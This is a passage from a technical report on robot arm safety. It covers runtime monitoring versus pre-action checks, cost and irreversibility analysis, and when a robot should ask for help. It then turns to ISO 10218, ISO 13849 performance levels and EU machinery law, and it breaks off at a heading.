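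A computer can stop one of Schneider's programs before its next instruction, but our arm needs 0.2 seconds to brake, and no command can stop a falling mug. A monitor can therefore prevent physical harm only if a sensor detects a warning sign while an effective response is still possible. A person walking towards the bench usually gives such a sign, but if the mug's handle snaps without warning, only a stronger mug could have prevented the spill.

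### When an approval goes out of date

Checks before the action have the opposite weakness. They can consider every consequence of a movement and still miss a problem because the scene has changed since the check. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, describe a robot that expected an open door and found it half open, and another that cut a lemon and had one half land outside the plate. In both cases, the next step may have been sensible when the robot planned it, but the scene no longer matched the plan.

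For our arm, we can calculate how long an approval remains valid. Suppose the camera shows a person 1.2 metres from the mug, and the arm must stay at least 0.68 metres from them. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks by 2.6 metres per second. The approval is then valid for only 0.2 seconds, the time it takes to close the spare 0.52 metres.

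The check uses some of that time. *Pre-VLA* (2026) presents a model that scores each action chunk before execution and has the policy try again if the score is poor. The model raised average task success in simulation from 30.79% to 37.62% and took 183.9 milliseconds per chunk. If our arm kept moving during this check, the approval would arrive with about 0.016 seconds left. If the arm stood still, only the person would be closing the gap, and about 0.14 seconds would remain.

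An approval can also become outdated when nobody else is in the room, because the robot's grip may slip. Liu and colleagues compared the policy's uncertainty when it issued a chunk with the risk that their monitor measured afterwards. In 48.4% of the failures, the policy had been confident but the monitor later measured a high risk. In another 25.2%, neither signal gave a warning. So a check of the policy's confidence would have passed the chunks that led to about three-quarters of the failures. A check that simulates the movement or tests the grip might have caught some of them, but it could not have used observations made after the check.

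The two methods differ in these respects:

| | Check before the action | Monitoring during the action |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The proposed movement, the latest observations and predicted consequences | What has happened since the movement began |
| Time allowed | As long as the robot can wait safely, sometimes minutes | Until the point of no return, often a fraction of a second |
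| Events covered | Dangers that the software can predict from the proposal and the scene | Slips, people arriving and other changes that a sensor detects in time |
| Possible response | Refuse the action, change it, run a test or ask a person | Slow down, stop, retreat or rewrite the remaining movement |
| Typical failure | Approving an action on the basis of wrong or outdated information | Raising the alarm too late or stopping a harmless action |

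A robot can combine checks before action with monitoring during action by attaching conditions to each approval. For example, the check might approve carrying a mug as long as nobody comes within 0.68 metres and the mug's measured weight stays constant. The monitor then has to test only those two conditions, which is much faster than judging the whole scene again. The robot also needs a fallback that the check has already verified, because there may be no time to plan one after a condition fails.

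### Checking the result after each step

Some evidence suggests that robots should put more effort into checking what they have just done than what they are about to do. The planning system of Oloo and colleagues checks both. Every action in its plan has preconditions, which must be true before the robot starts, and effects, which should be true afterwards. For example, before the robot picks up a cup from a table, its hand must be empty and the cup must be on the table. Afterwards, the robot should be holding the cup.

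A vision-language model checks each condition by answering a yes-or-no question worded five ways, and the majority answer counts. If a condition is false, the software corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

In April 2026 the team reported testing the robot on five simulated household tasks with both kinds of check and with each kind alone. The robot completed 66.5% of tasks on average with both, 53.0% with only effect checks, and 41.5% with only precondition checks. When it had to heat a frozen pie, however, precondition checks alone did better than effect checks alone, with 35.0% against 26.7%.

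Oloo and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of effect checks to the failures they built into the simulation. Every attempt to grasp or cut something had a 50% chance of failing, and the failure became visible only afterwards. With fewer failed grasps and more people moving things around, precondition checks would probably have looked better. The two kinds of check also overlap, because "the robot is holding the cup" is both an effect of grasping it and a precondition of placing it on a shelf. A precondition check can therefore detect a failed grasp one action later. If a cut fails at the end of a task, though, there may be no later action whose precondition check would detect it.

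These results support checking an action's effects when the robot can try again. If each grasp has a 50% chance of success and the robot notices every failure, it will hold the cup within three attempts 87.5% of the time. The robot could retry after the simulated failures because a failed grasp left the object where it was or dropped it nearby, and a failed cut left the object whole.

The argument does not carry over to irreversible harm. Suppose the robot would drop the mug in 2% of our carries because of a bad grip. A perfect effect check detects every drop, but the spill rate is still 2%. A precondition check that finds only half of the bad grips reduces it to 1%. Detecting a failure afterwards helps when the robot can try again, as with a lemon it failed to cut, but not when it has cut a lemon it should have left whole.

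Checking effects is still useful around dangerous actions. A robot that detects a spill can switch off a hotplate or call for help before the damage spreads. A robot can also check the effects of a harmless step before it starts a dangerous one. For instance, the arm could lift the mug 5 millimetres, hold it there for a second and check whether it is slipping. If the grip fails at that height, the mug will probably land upright with a small splash, and the robot will not go on to carry it past the person. The test adds one second and provides information about the grip that a camera image taken beforehand could not.

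### How short action chunks bring the methods together

The difference between checking and monitoring depends partly on how much the robot moves between checks. If a check runs only before each chunk of movement, it has to allow for everything a person could do before the next check. For our arm, this adds 2.6 metres to the required separation for every second between checks, assuming the arm and the person keep moving towards each other.

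| Time between checks | Example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | A fast runtime monitor | 0.71 m |
| 0.1 s | Five steps at 50 steps per second | 0.94 m |
| 0.4 s | Eight steps at 20 steps per second | 1.7 m |
| 5 s | Fifty steps at 10 steps per second | 13.7 m |

The arm needs a separate monitor if each chunk lasts 5 seconds, because no bench has 13.7 metres of free space around it. With 0.1-second chunks, the check before the next chunk does nearly the same job as a monitor during the current one.

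Many systems already work with short chunks. Two policies in *FailureSpot* (2026) predict 50 and 10 steps respectively, but both execute only the first five before taking a new observation. VLA-TuG is hard to assign to either category. It was designed as a runtime monitor, but its score takes about 0.1 milliseconds to compute and is ready before the robot starts the 0.4-second chunk it scores. If the robot waits for the score, VLA-TuG checks that chunk before action and also monitors the whole task. The shields described earlier go further by repeating their check in every control cycle. D-World compares prediction with measurement after each chunk, though far more slowly.

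More frequent replanning also helped the robot in CheckVLA complete its tasks, and it helped more when the monitor's alarms triggered the extra replanning. When Liu and colleagues increased the average number of policy calls per run from 7.8 to 10.1 at fixed intervals, success rose from 23.1% to 27.6%. Success reached 31.5% with about the same number of calls when the extra ones were made in response to alarms.

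Shorter chunks have drawbacks. A check that takes 184 milliseconds cannot keep up with a new chunk every 100 milliseconds, and some policies perform worse when they replan too early. Short chunks also don't help if a single step causes the harm. Opening the gripper above the bench or releasing a drop from a pipette takes only one command. The last useful check is the one before that command, even if the robot takes a new image every hundredth of a second.

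## How much checking an action deserves

A robot arm would rarely spill anything if it simulated every movement, proved it safe and then asked a person to approve it, but it might take hours to clear a table. Most of a robot's everyday actions, such as folding towels, need little checking. Designers therefore have to decide which actions to check and how thoroughly.

### When a check pays

Suppose an action causes harm with probability *p*, and the harm costs *L*. A check that catches a share *d* of harmful actions saves *pdL* per action on average. It costs *c* each time it runs. It also blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, and each of those false alarms costs *B*, for example because an employee has to carry the mug instead. The check pays when

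*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Suppose an action causes harm once in 10,000 times, and a check that costs 1 cent catches 90% of harmful actions. The check also blocks 2% of harmless actions, and each false alarm costs 50 cents. False alarms therefore add about 1 cent per action, which brings the total cost to about 2 cents. If the worst outcome is a $50 breakage, the check prevents an average loss of less than half a cent per action, so it isn't worth running. If the worst outcome is an injury that costs $1 million, the check prevents an average loss of $90 per action, about 4,500 times its cost. The check breaks even when the loss is about $222.

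The check is worth its cost if a scarred hand is valued at anything above $222, so the exact price hardly matters here, even though people disagree about whether anyone can put a price on such an injury. The probability of harm is a bigger problem, because nobody can measure a chance as small as one in 100,000 from a few hundred test runs. If that is the true chance, the break-even loss rises to about $2,200.

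### What irreversibility adds

The rule has no term for irreversibility. A large *L* can reflect that a permanent loss is often worse than a repairable one, but it does not account for losing the chance to use what one learns later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of natural land to show that losing this chance makes an irreversible decision less valuable, even to someone who does not mind risk.

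For example, a laboratory robot could use the last millilitre of a patient's blood sample today for a test worth $1,000. Tomorrow a scan will show whether a different test on the same sample is needed. There is a 30% chance that the second test will be needed, which would make it worth $3,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. If the laboratory had to commit today, it would choose the first test, because the second is worth only $900 on average. But if it waits for the scan, it can run whichever test turns out to be worth more. Even if the delay costs $100, waiting is worth an average of 0.3 × 3,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = $1,500.

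Using the sample today therefore loses $500 on average, even if the robot runs the test perfectly. If the patient could give an equivalent sample tomorrow, there would be no reason to wait, and if the scan gave the laboratory no useful information, waiting would only waste $100. So irreversibility justifies extra caution when useful information is still to come. Checking before acting is one way to get that information, but if the action is reversible, the robot can often learn as much by trying it.

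Reversibility also helps when nobody knows *L*. If a robot can undo an action for 20 cents, a mistake costs about 20 cents plus any harm done in the meantime, even if nobody foresaw the mistake. But many irreversible actions, such as watering a plant, are harmless.

### Two ways to define reversibility

One objection to any reversibility test is that, strictly speaking, nothing is reversible. An arm that puts a mug back exactly where it was has still used electricity and worn its joints a little. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this problem by using a probability. A robot's plan is safe at level δ if the robot could still get back to its starting state with probability at least δ when someone recalls it:

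P(return to *s*₀ | follow π₁ until time *T*, then π₂) ≥ δ.

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, π₁ is the outward plan, *T* is the unknown moment of recall and π₂ is a return plan. They compare this to a novice flying a model helicopter, who stays low enough that switching it off would still land it safely. The return plan has to work given what the robot knows. If one of two paths certainly leads back but the robot can't tell which, the outward plan may still be unsafe.

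Researchers tested the idea on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could easily drive into a crater it couldn't climb out of. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty |
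|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Caution can help a robot learn, despite the common objection that it makes robots useless. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment, the rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. But the strictest of the three requirements greatly reduced exploration, and a guaranteed return was impossible on this terrain. The safety calculation is also hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that a computer can test efficiently. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computing.

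This kind of test covers only what the state description includes. If the state consists only of the arm's joint angles, an arm can scald someone, return to its resting position and still pass. Kim and colleagues count unrecoverable task states as safety failures, alongside injury and damage to objects, so a useful description has to include the person, the objects and the progress of the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure instead how many possibilities an action destroys. Their measure is

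*D* = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0),

where the sum covers all *n* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the robot can reach *x* from the current state *s*. In the simplest version it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. The baseline *b* is the state things would be in if the robot had done nothing.

Three mugs that can each be intact or broken have eight possible states. If the robot breaks one mug, four of the eight become unreachable and *D* is 0.5. If it breaks all three, seven become unreachable and *D* is 0.875. A penalty based only on whether the robot can restore the starting state is at its maximum in both cases, so after breaking one mug the robot has no reason to spare the others.

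The new measure gives the robot only a weak reason to avoid breaking more mugs after the first. With a hundred mugs, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking them all. The measure also treats all states as equally important, so a scalded hand may count no more than a chipped mug. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about more.

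They subtract a multiple of *D* from the robot's reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions. The robot will then walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, but it will still break eggs if someone asks for an omelette. They tested this in small grid worlds and note that the exact calculation is not practical for anything more complex.

### Learning from experience what cannot be undone

A robot can estimate reversibility from the order of events. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run, shown in random order, came first. This training doesn't require anyone to label the data. A mug moves from left to right about as often as from right to left, so the network can't predict the order much better than chance. But an intact mug always comes before its fragments, so the network learns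 to order them with confidence. The software treats a change as irreversible if the network is confident enough about the order.

Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, that the robot returns to the state it was in before the action. They prove that their learned score, if accurate, is at least half the probability that the robot returns under its current policy. A score near zero therefore means that the robot would rarely return, but a high score does not show that it would.

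The score served as a penalty during training and as a filter that rejects a low-scoring action and draws another. In a test where a cart had to balance a pole, the filter let a policy that moved at random keep the pole balanced seemingly indefinitely, in runs of up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The network had learned from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average.

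In another test, an agent learned to cross a garden without ever stepping on the grass, even during training, although it learned more slowly. The penalty also helped an agent solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a bad push of a box can make the level impossible to finish. All these tests were simulations. The result also depends on the threshold, since a lax one misses irreversible actions and a strict one can stop the agent from learning its task.

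The order of events can also reflect habit. If a robot always moves the mug from the shelf to the bench and a person always puts it back after the recording ends, the network may treat the move as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists this as one of four weaknesses of the method, along with its fixed time window, its single threshold for all situations and its inability to undo a bad step.

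Their own method counts how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps. When a step turns out much worse than expected, the method puts the agent back where it was before the step. In a grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%, and further tests showed that the resets were the critical component. The result is weak evidence for physical robots, which cannot reset a bench with hot water on it the way software can reset a simulation.

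As with world models, recordings of serious harm are too rare for the network to learn much from. A recording may also end before the harm is visible, as when a scald blisters later.

### Would a list of forbidden acts work better?

A list is easier to inspect and test than a learned estimate, and it works the first time, but it misses any danger that nobody listed. Moldovan and Abbeel also construct a theoretical case in which the same action in the same state belongs to both a safe plan and an unsafe one, so a list that either forbids or permits that action must block the safe plan or allow the unsafe one.

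In *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011), the robot first looks for a designer's rule that fits the situation. If there is none, it estimates how hard the action would be to undo and blocks it if undoing it would be too hard. For example, a cleaning robot with no rule about chairs may push one aside if it can go round and push it back without using too much time or energy.

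The simplest version of his test needs no model of the surroundings. A robot 12 units from a wall drives 10 forward and 10 back and is again 12 units away, so the movement was reversible. If it starts 8 units away, it hits the wall after 8, drives 10 back and ends up 10 units away instead of 8. By avoiding movements that don't return it to its starting point, the robot avoids hitting walls.

Gavšin accepts that a robot guided by reversibility alone would do nothing in most environments. Useful work, such as cleaning a floor, is often irreversible, and his rules can permit it. But in his design any matching rule determines whether an action is allowed, so a general permission to push chairs would also apply to a chair with a full mug on it. It would be safer if a prohibition were final and a permission skipped the reversibility test only for the specific effect the designer intended.

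### Four levels of checking

Many of the systems described so far apply the same check to every action. The cost rule suggests using more demanding checks only where more is at stake. Depending on the stakes, a robot could act without a check, simulate the action first, verify it formally or ask a person. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a system that simulates a proposed grasp, examines the approach, the contact and the clearance around the gripper, and can revise the grasp before the arm moves.

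The table uses the figures from the first example. It assumes that each check catches 90% of the harmful actions that earlier checks missed, and that every check has the same false alarm costs. The costs per action are invented.

| Level | Cost per action | Pays if the possible loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | none | – |
| Simulate | $0.01 | $220 |
| Verify formally | $0.10 | $12,000 |
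| Ask a person | $1 | $1.1 million |

The thresholds rise steeply partly because each check leaves only a tenth of the risk for the next one to catch. If the initial chance of harm is one in 1,000, every threshold falls to a tenth of its value, and asking a person is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about $110,000. If a robot carries near-boiling water past someone, a spill could easily cause that much harm.

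The order of the levels can change. The shields described earlier take less than a millisecond, while D-World's simulations take minutes, so a robot should run a shield on every movement and simulate only a few. Because false alarms cost money, even a free check with the same false alarms is worth running only if the possible loss exceeds about $110. A second check is worth less than the table suggests if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

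### When a robot should ask a person

A person may know something the robot cannot see, for example that the kettle has just boiled. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the best-known method for deciding when to ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score, and the software keeps those above a threshold set by conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks a person if several do. For instance, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both options may remain.

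Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real arm that sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partial information about. The arm completed 74% of tasks with help, close to the target of 75%, and 38% without. But it requested help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials.

A robot using KnowNo asks for help when it is uncertain which action to take, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. It would ask which of two identical cold mugs to fetch, but would carry hot water past someone without asking if only one option passed the confidence threshold. A robot should therefore also ask when it is confident but a mistake would be permanent and severe.

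The method is also hard to apply to policies that output movements directly. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) explain in *INSIGHT* that such a policy has no short list of options to choose from, and that its errors often build up gradually. They trained a small network to detect when the policy needs help, based on how its uncertainty changes within an action chunk. The network flagged a need for help in 47% of steps in failed runs and about 5% in successful ones.

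That 5% still comes to about 0.7 needless requests per successful run. At that rate, an arm that makes 200 carries a day would make about 140 needless requests. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that too many requests can frustrate operators, disrupt their work and lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings.

It is easy to see why. If one carry in 10,000 is dangerous and the arm asks before all 200 carries a day, the person sees a dangerous request about once every 50 days. Suppose the routine wears down their attention until they notice only 30% of the dangers. Now suppose that software forwards only the four riskiest carries each day, that these include 80% of the dangerous ones, and that the person, who is now paying attention, notices 90% of those. They then catch 72% of the dangers with a fiftieth of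 the requests. (The attention figures are invented, but the approach works whenever fewer requests make people sufficiently more careful.)

Jiang and colleagues trained a policy to ask for help only when it is likely to improve the outcome. Their robot explored tunnels while a remote operator could suggest where to go next. The software learned to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. In simulations and a user study, the policy made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices without making experts do worse.

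Their work also casts doubt on the assumption in KnowNo's guarantee that the person always answers correctly, because even experts sometimes intervene at the wrong time or in the wrong way. But progress is a poor signal for irreversible harm, because our arm can make good progress across the bench until the mug hits someone's hand.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot that learns to estimate whether it could recover from its present state and asks for help when recovery seems unlikely. This works well for a robot stuck behind a shelf, because a person can free it. To prevent a scald, the robot would have to apply the estimate to the state it expects to reach, and ask before it moves.

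### When waiting does the damage

Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a pan of oil catches fire and a robot arm could slide a lid over it. If the arm waits for someone to answer a question, the kitchen may burn. Blocking the action then costs far more than 50 cents.

The cost rule needs a correction here. It assumes that blocking a harmful action costs nothing, which is roughly true when *B* is tiny compared with *L*. In an emergency, the fire keeps burning whenever the check blocks the arm, whether or not the block was justified. The check therefore pays only when

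*pd*(*L* − *B*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Suppose a robot arm trying to put out a pan fire has a 5% chance of knocking the pan over, which would cause $50,000 of damage, while leaving the fire alone would cause $20,000. A check that blocks 90% of the bad movements saves $1,350 on average. If it also blocks 10% of the good ones, those false alarms cost $1,900 on average, so the arm should act without the check. If it blocks only 5% of the good ones, they cost $950, and the check is worth running as long as the delay costs less than $400.

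Measures of side effects can also go wrong in emergencies, because they depend on what counts as doing nothing. A measure that compares the present with the starting state gives a robot a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including a person eating lunch. In a sushi restaurant test by Krakovna and colleagues, the robot took the dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it. Comparing the present with what would have happened without the robot's last action removed that incentive, but it also means the robot gets no penalty for letting the pan burn, since the pan would have burned anyway.

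With the same baseline, a robot can also cause harm without being penalised. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the software does not penalise the driver for spilling coffee. Our arm has a similar problem if "doing nothing" means cutting the power while it holds the mug. The mug would fall, so a spill from careless carrying would count as no worse than the baseline. A better baseline would be to stop smoothly and keep hold of the mug.

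A short list of rules is also most helpful in emergencies, because there is no time to simulate or ask. A designer can decide in advance that the arm may turn off the heat without asking, since anyone can turn it back on, and that it must never pour water on burning oil. The designer can also verify the movement with the lid beforehand and set a time limit for any question to a person. If nobody answers within two seconds, the arm should carry out the prepared response.

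## What robot safety standards and EU law require

No robot safety standard appears to require a robot to simulate or verify each action before it acts, and EU machinery law doesn't either. Both require someone to assess the risks of the whole machine before anyone uses it, and both call for safety functions, such as a protective stop, that work while it runs. If a laboratory installs our arm to carry near-boiling water, an engineer has to assess that job once, and the arm may then do it a thousand times without any check on the individual movements.

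A standard is a document that a committee of experts agrees on. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An EU regulation binds everyone who sells a product it covers in the EU, but it mostly sets the required result and leaves the method open.

### ISO 10218 covers the application, including the mug

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and ISO published new editions of both its parts in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, which counts as an incomplete machine because an arm alone has no specific task yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot application, meaning the arm and its gripper, the objects it handles, its task program and the surrounding equipment. The engineer therefore has to assess the mug and the water as well.

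Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories. The same robot arm in a café or private kitchen would need a different standard.

Part 2 also excludes some hazards inside those workplaces, including those from "handling loads the nature of which could lead to dangerous situations", such as molten metals and acids. Near-boiling water is not one of the listed examples but arguably belongs with them. If it does, an engineer who follows the standard fully has addressed the arm's hazards but still has to assess the risk of scalding separately. The limits of the exclusion are unclear, because Part 2 also has clauses on hazardous substances and temperature.

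ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in both parts because it considers only an application to be collaborative. This fits our example, where the same arm may be safe beside a person when it carries a folded towel and dangerous when it carries the mug. Part 2 describes three ways for people and robots to share a space. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps away from people. Power and force limiting allows contact below the limits for pain. Only speed and separation monitoring suits a robot that carries the mug by itself, because the contact limits do not cover hot liquid.

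### Which safety functions a robot must have

The 2011 editions required much the same reliability for every safety-related control function. The new Part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each its own default performance level, from a to e, with e the strictest. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives four examples:

| Safety function | When a robot needs it | What it does | Default level |
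|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | Stops all hazardous functions | c |
| Protective stop | Always | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop, for example when a person releases a hand-held switch | d |
| Reduced speed | Always | Limits speed to 250 millimetres per second or less | d |

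The emergency stop has the lowest default level of the four, which makes sense because it is a backup that works only if somebody presses a button in time. Designers can use a different level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these defaults informative, but the table of contents of Part 2 marks it as normative, which would make it part of the requirements.

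The limit of 250 millimetres per second applies to manual operation at reduced speed, which ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* distinguishes from manual operation at high speed and from automatic operation. The limit mainly protects people who stand close to the arm while programming or adjusting it. In automatic operation, our arm may move at 1 metre per second if other safeguards protect the person at the bench.

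Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak arms that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and their safety functions usually need only level b. Class II covers the rest, the vast majority. Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force a Class I arm can exert, but this cannot show that the load is harmless, so the engineer has to consider the load separately when assessing the application.

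Engineers then have to verify and validate the result. Part 2 has separate clauses on guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the contact limits. Part 1 has a normative annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Measuring these for our arm would test the reaction time and braking rate that most of the calculations so far depend on.

No clause heading in either part mentions checking individual movements. The closest provisions are two safety functions in Part 1, which limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance. If an engineer sets the distance limit at 7.5 centimetres, our arm may move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, because it could not stop in that distance from a higher speed. The limit applies to every movement, including ones nobody has reviewed. It resembles a shield that takes account of how the arm brakes but not of where the person is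 or what is in the mug.

### An irreversible injury raises the required level by two grades

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, contains a method for choosing a performance level, called the risk graph. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain how it works. For each safety function, the designer imagines the machine without that function and judges three things:

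1. **Severity.** The grade is S1 or S2, the classes for reversible and irreversible injury described earlier.
2. **Exposure.** The grade is F2 if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise it is F1.
3. **Avoidance.** The grade is P1 if a person could get out of the way under specific conditions and P2 if they would have almost no chance.

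The three grades together give the required level:

| Exposure and avoidance | Reversible injury (S1) | Irreversible injury or death (S2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, avoidable (F1, P1) | a | c |
| Rare, hard to avoid (F1, P2) | b | d |
| Frequent, avoidable (F2, P1) | b | d |
| Frequent, hard to avoid (F2, P2) | c | e |

In every row, the level is two grades higher for an irreversible injury than for a reversible one. Each level corresponds to a range for the average hourly probability that the safety function fails dangerously. The right-hand column converts the upper end of that range into years for a machine that runs 2,000 hours a year.

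| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 50 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 170 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 500 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 years |

Two grades therefore reduce the highest permitted failure rate by a factor of between 10 and 33, depending on the starting point.

The person at our bench sits within reach of the arm all day, which gives F2, and has little chance of dodging a mug moving at 1 metre per second, which gives P2. A deep scald is S2, so the graph requires level e. If the water were only hot enough to redden the skin, level c would be enough. If the arm moved slowly enough for the person to pull back in time, the required level for near-boiling water would fall from e to d.

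Designers may also lower the level by one grade if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely, for instance with reliability data or the accident record of comparable machines. Hauke and colleagues point out that the likelihood is hard to judge for new components that nobody has practical experience with. A new learned policy has no long record and few comparable machines, so its designer has no good basis for claiming the reduction.

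For industrial robots, the graph often does not decide the required level. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) presents it as guidance for cases where the standard for the particular type of machine sets no level. ISO 10218-2 sets a default of d for a protective stop, whether the arm carries a towel or near-boiling water. This default seems to assume an irreversible injury, since the graph never requires more than c for a reversible one, but it is still one level below what the graph gives for our mug. A designer who accepts the default will miss this difference but may find it by carrying out the full risk assessment.

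### What a performance level leaves out

A performance level measures how reliably the control system performs a safety function, not whether that function suits the hazard. During a protective stop at level e, our arm still travels 20 centimetres and throws water over the rim.

The learned checks described in earlier sections are far less reliable than these levels require. Suppose an arm's policy proposes one dangerous movement in a working year of 2,000 hours, and a learned check misses 5% of such movements. The rate of dangerous misses would be 0.05 / 2,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within the range for level a. If the policy proposes a dangerous movement every hour, the rate rises to 0.05 per hour, 500 times the highest rate level a permits. The comparison is rough, because performance levels were not designed to measure how well a learned model judges a scene.

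Testing cannot easily close this gap. The upper limit for level d is one failure in a million hours. Engineers would need about 3 million hours of use without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a check fails less often than that. One arm running day and night would take more than 340 years. A fleet of 1,000 arms could do it in about four months, but only if the policy, the check and the conditions stayed the same.

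The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a clause on safety software, with headings for embedded software, application software and programming languages but none for learned models. For now, it seems best to meet the required performance level with conventional safety functions alone and to add learned checks on top. This works well for collisions but leaves a gap where no conventional function exists, as when a robot is about to pour water over a laptop.

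### When the robot composes its own task program

An engineer can validate a conventional arm together with its task program, but a robot with a learned policy has no fixed program, and anyone can change its task with a sentence. If someone asks our arm for the scissors instead of the water, both the program and the object differ from the ones the engineer assessed.

One way to apply ISO 10218-2 to such a robot is to treat the policy as the task program and validate it as a whole. Since nobody can test every movement the policy might make, validation would rely on a sample of them. Two hundred successful carries of the mug would support a modest claim about how the robot carries that mug, but almost no claim about how it carries scissors.

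Engineers can instead validate only the limits around the policy. They assume the policy may command any movement and show that the safety functions still keep the arm slow enough, inside a fixed region and away from people. This works better for collisions, and the shields described earlier suit it because their guarantees do not depend on the policy. But it works poorly for harms that depend on what the arm is holding, such as a bottle of bleach.

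A check on the robot's plan could cover part of what remains. The engineer would assess a list of objects and tasks, and software would reject any plan that went beyond it. This would keep the robot within its validated application, provided the software recognises the objects correctly. But the robot would lose some of the flexibility that people buy a general-purpose policy for.

The duty to assess risks might also indirectly require a pre-action check. An engineer who finds an unacceptable risk has to reduce it. Suppose the engineer finds that the policy sometimes tilts a full mug above somebody's hand, and the work allows neither a lid nor a barrier. Checking each tilt before the arm makes it may then be the only adequate measure left, even though no clause mentions such a check.

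### Service robots, humanoids and the United States

ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry, and its current edition dates from 2014. A 2024 draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It excludes medical robots, toys and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 but had not published the revised standard by June 2026.

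The 2024 draft has a clause headed "Autonomous decisions and actions", which has no counterpart among the headings of ISO 10218. The clause is about a page long and has the same subheadings as the clauses on many other hazards in the draft, including safe design, safeguards, information for users and validation. None of these subheadings refers to verifying each decision. The draft primarily covers human safety, so it would largely not address a service robot that ruined something irreplaceable without hurting anyone.

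A separate project, ISO 25874, may bring the two families of standards closer together. DPS, the Albanian standards body, lists it as a working draft from January 2026 that sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

Robots that have to balance fit none of these standards well, because cutting the power makes them fall. ISO's planned standard for them, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Until ISO publishes it, the manufacturer of a walking humanoid has to build a safety case from general standards and from rules written for machines that can safely lose power.

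The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is also voluntary. It comes from the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but it can penalise employers who expose workers to recognised serious hazards, and a published standard is useful evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

### From voluntary standard to EU law

Under EU law, a machine that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal of the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show for themselves that the machine is safe enough.

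On 7 September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the list of harmonised standards under the 2006 Machinery Directive. The same decision repeals that list from 20 January 2027, when a new law replaces the directive, so the listing lasts 135 days. The list also includes ISO 13849-1:2023, which became a harmonised standard in 2024 according to NSAI, the Irish standards body. The presumption of conformity will continue only if the Commission lists the standards again under the new law.

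The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. If near-boiling water is one of the dangerous loads that ISO 10218-2 leaves out, an arm that complies with the standard is not presumed to be safe against scalds.

### The Machinery Regulation

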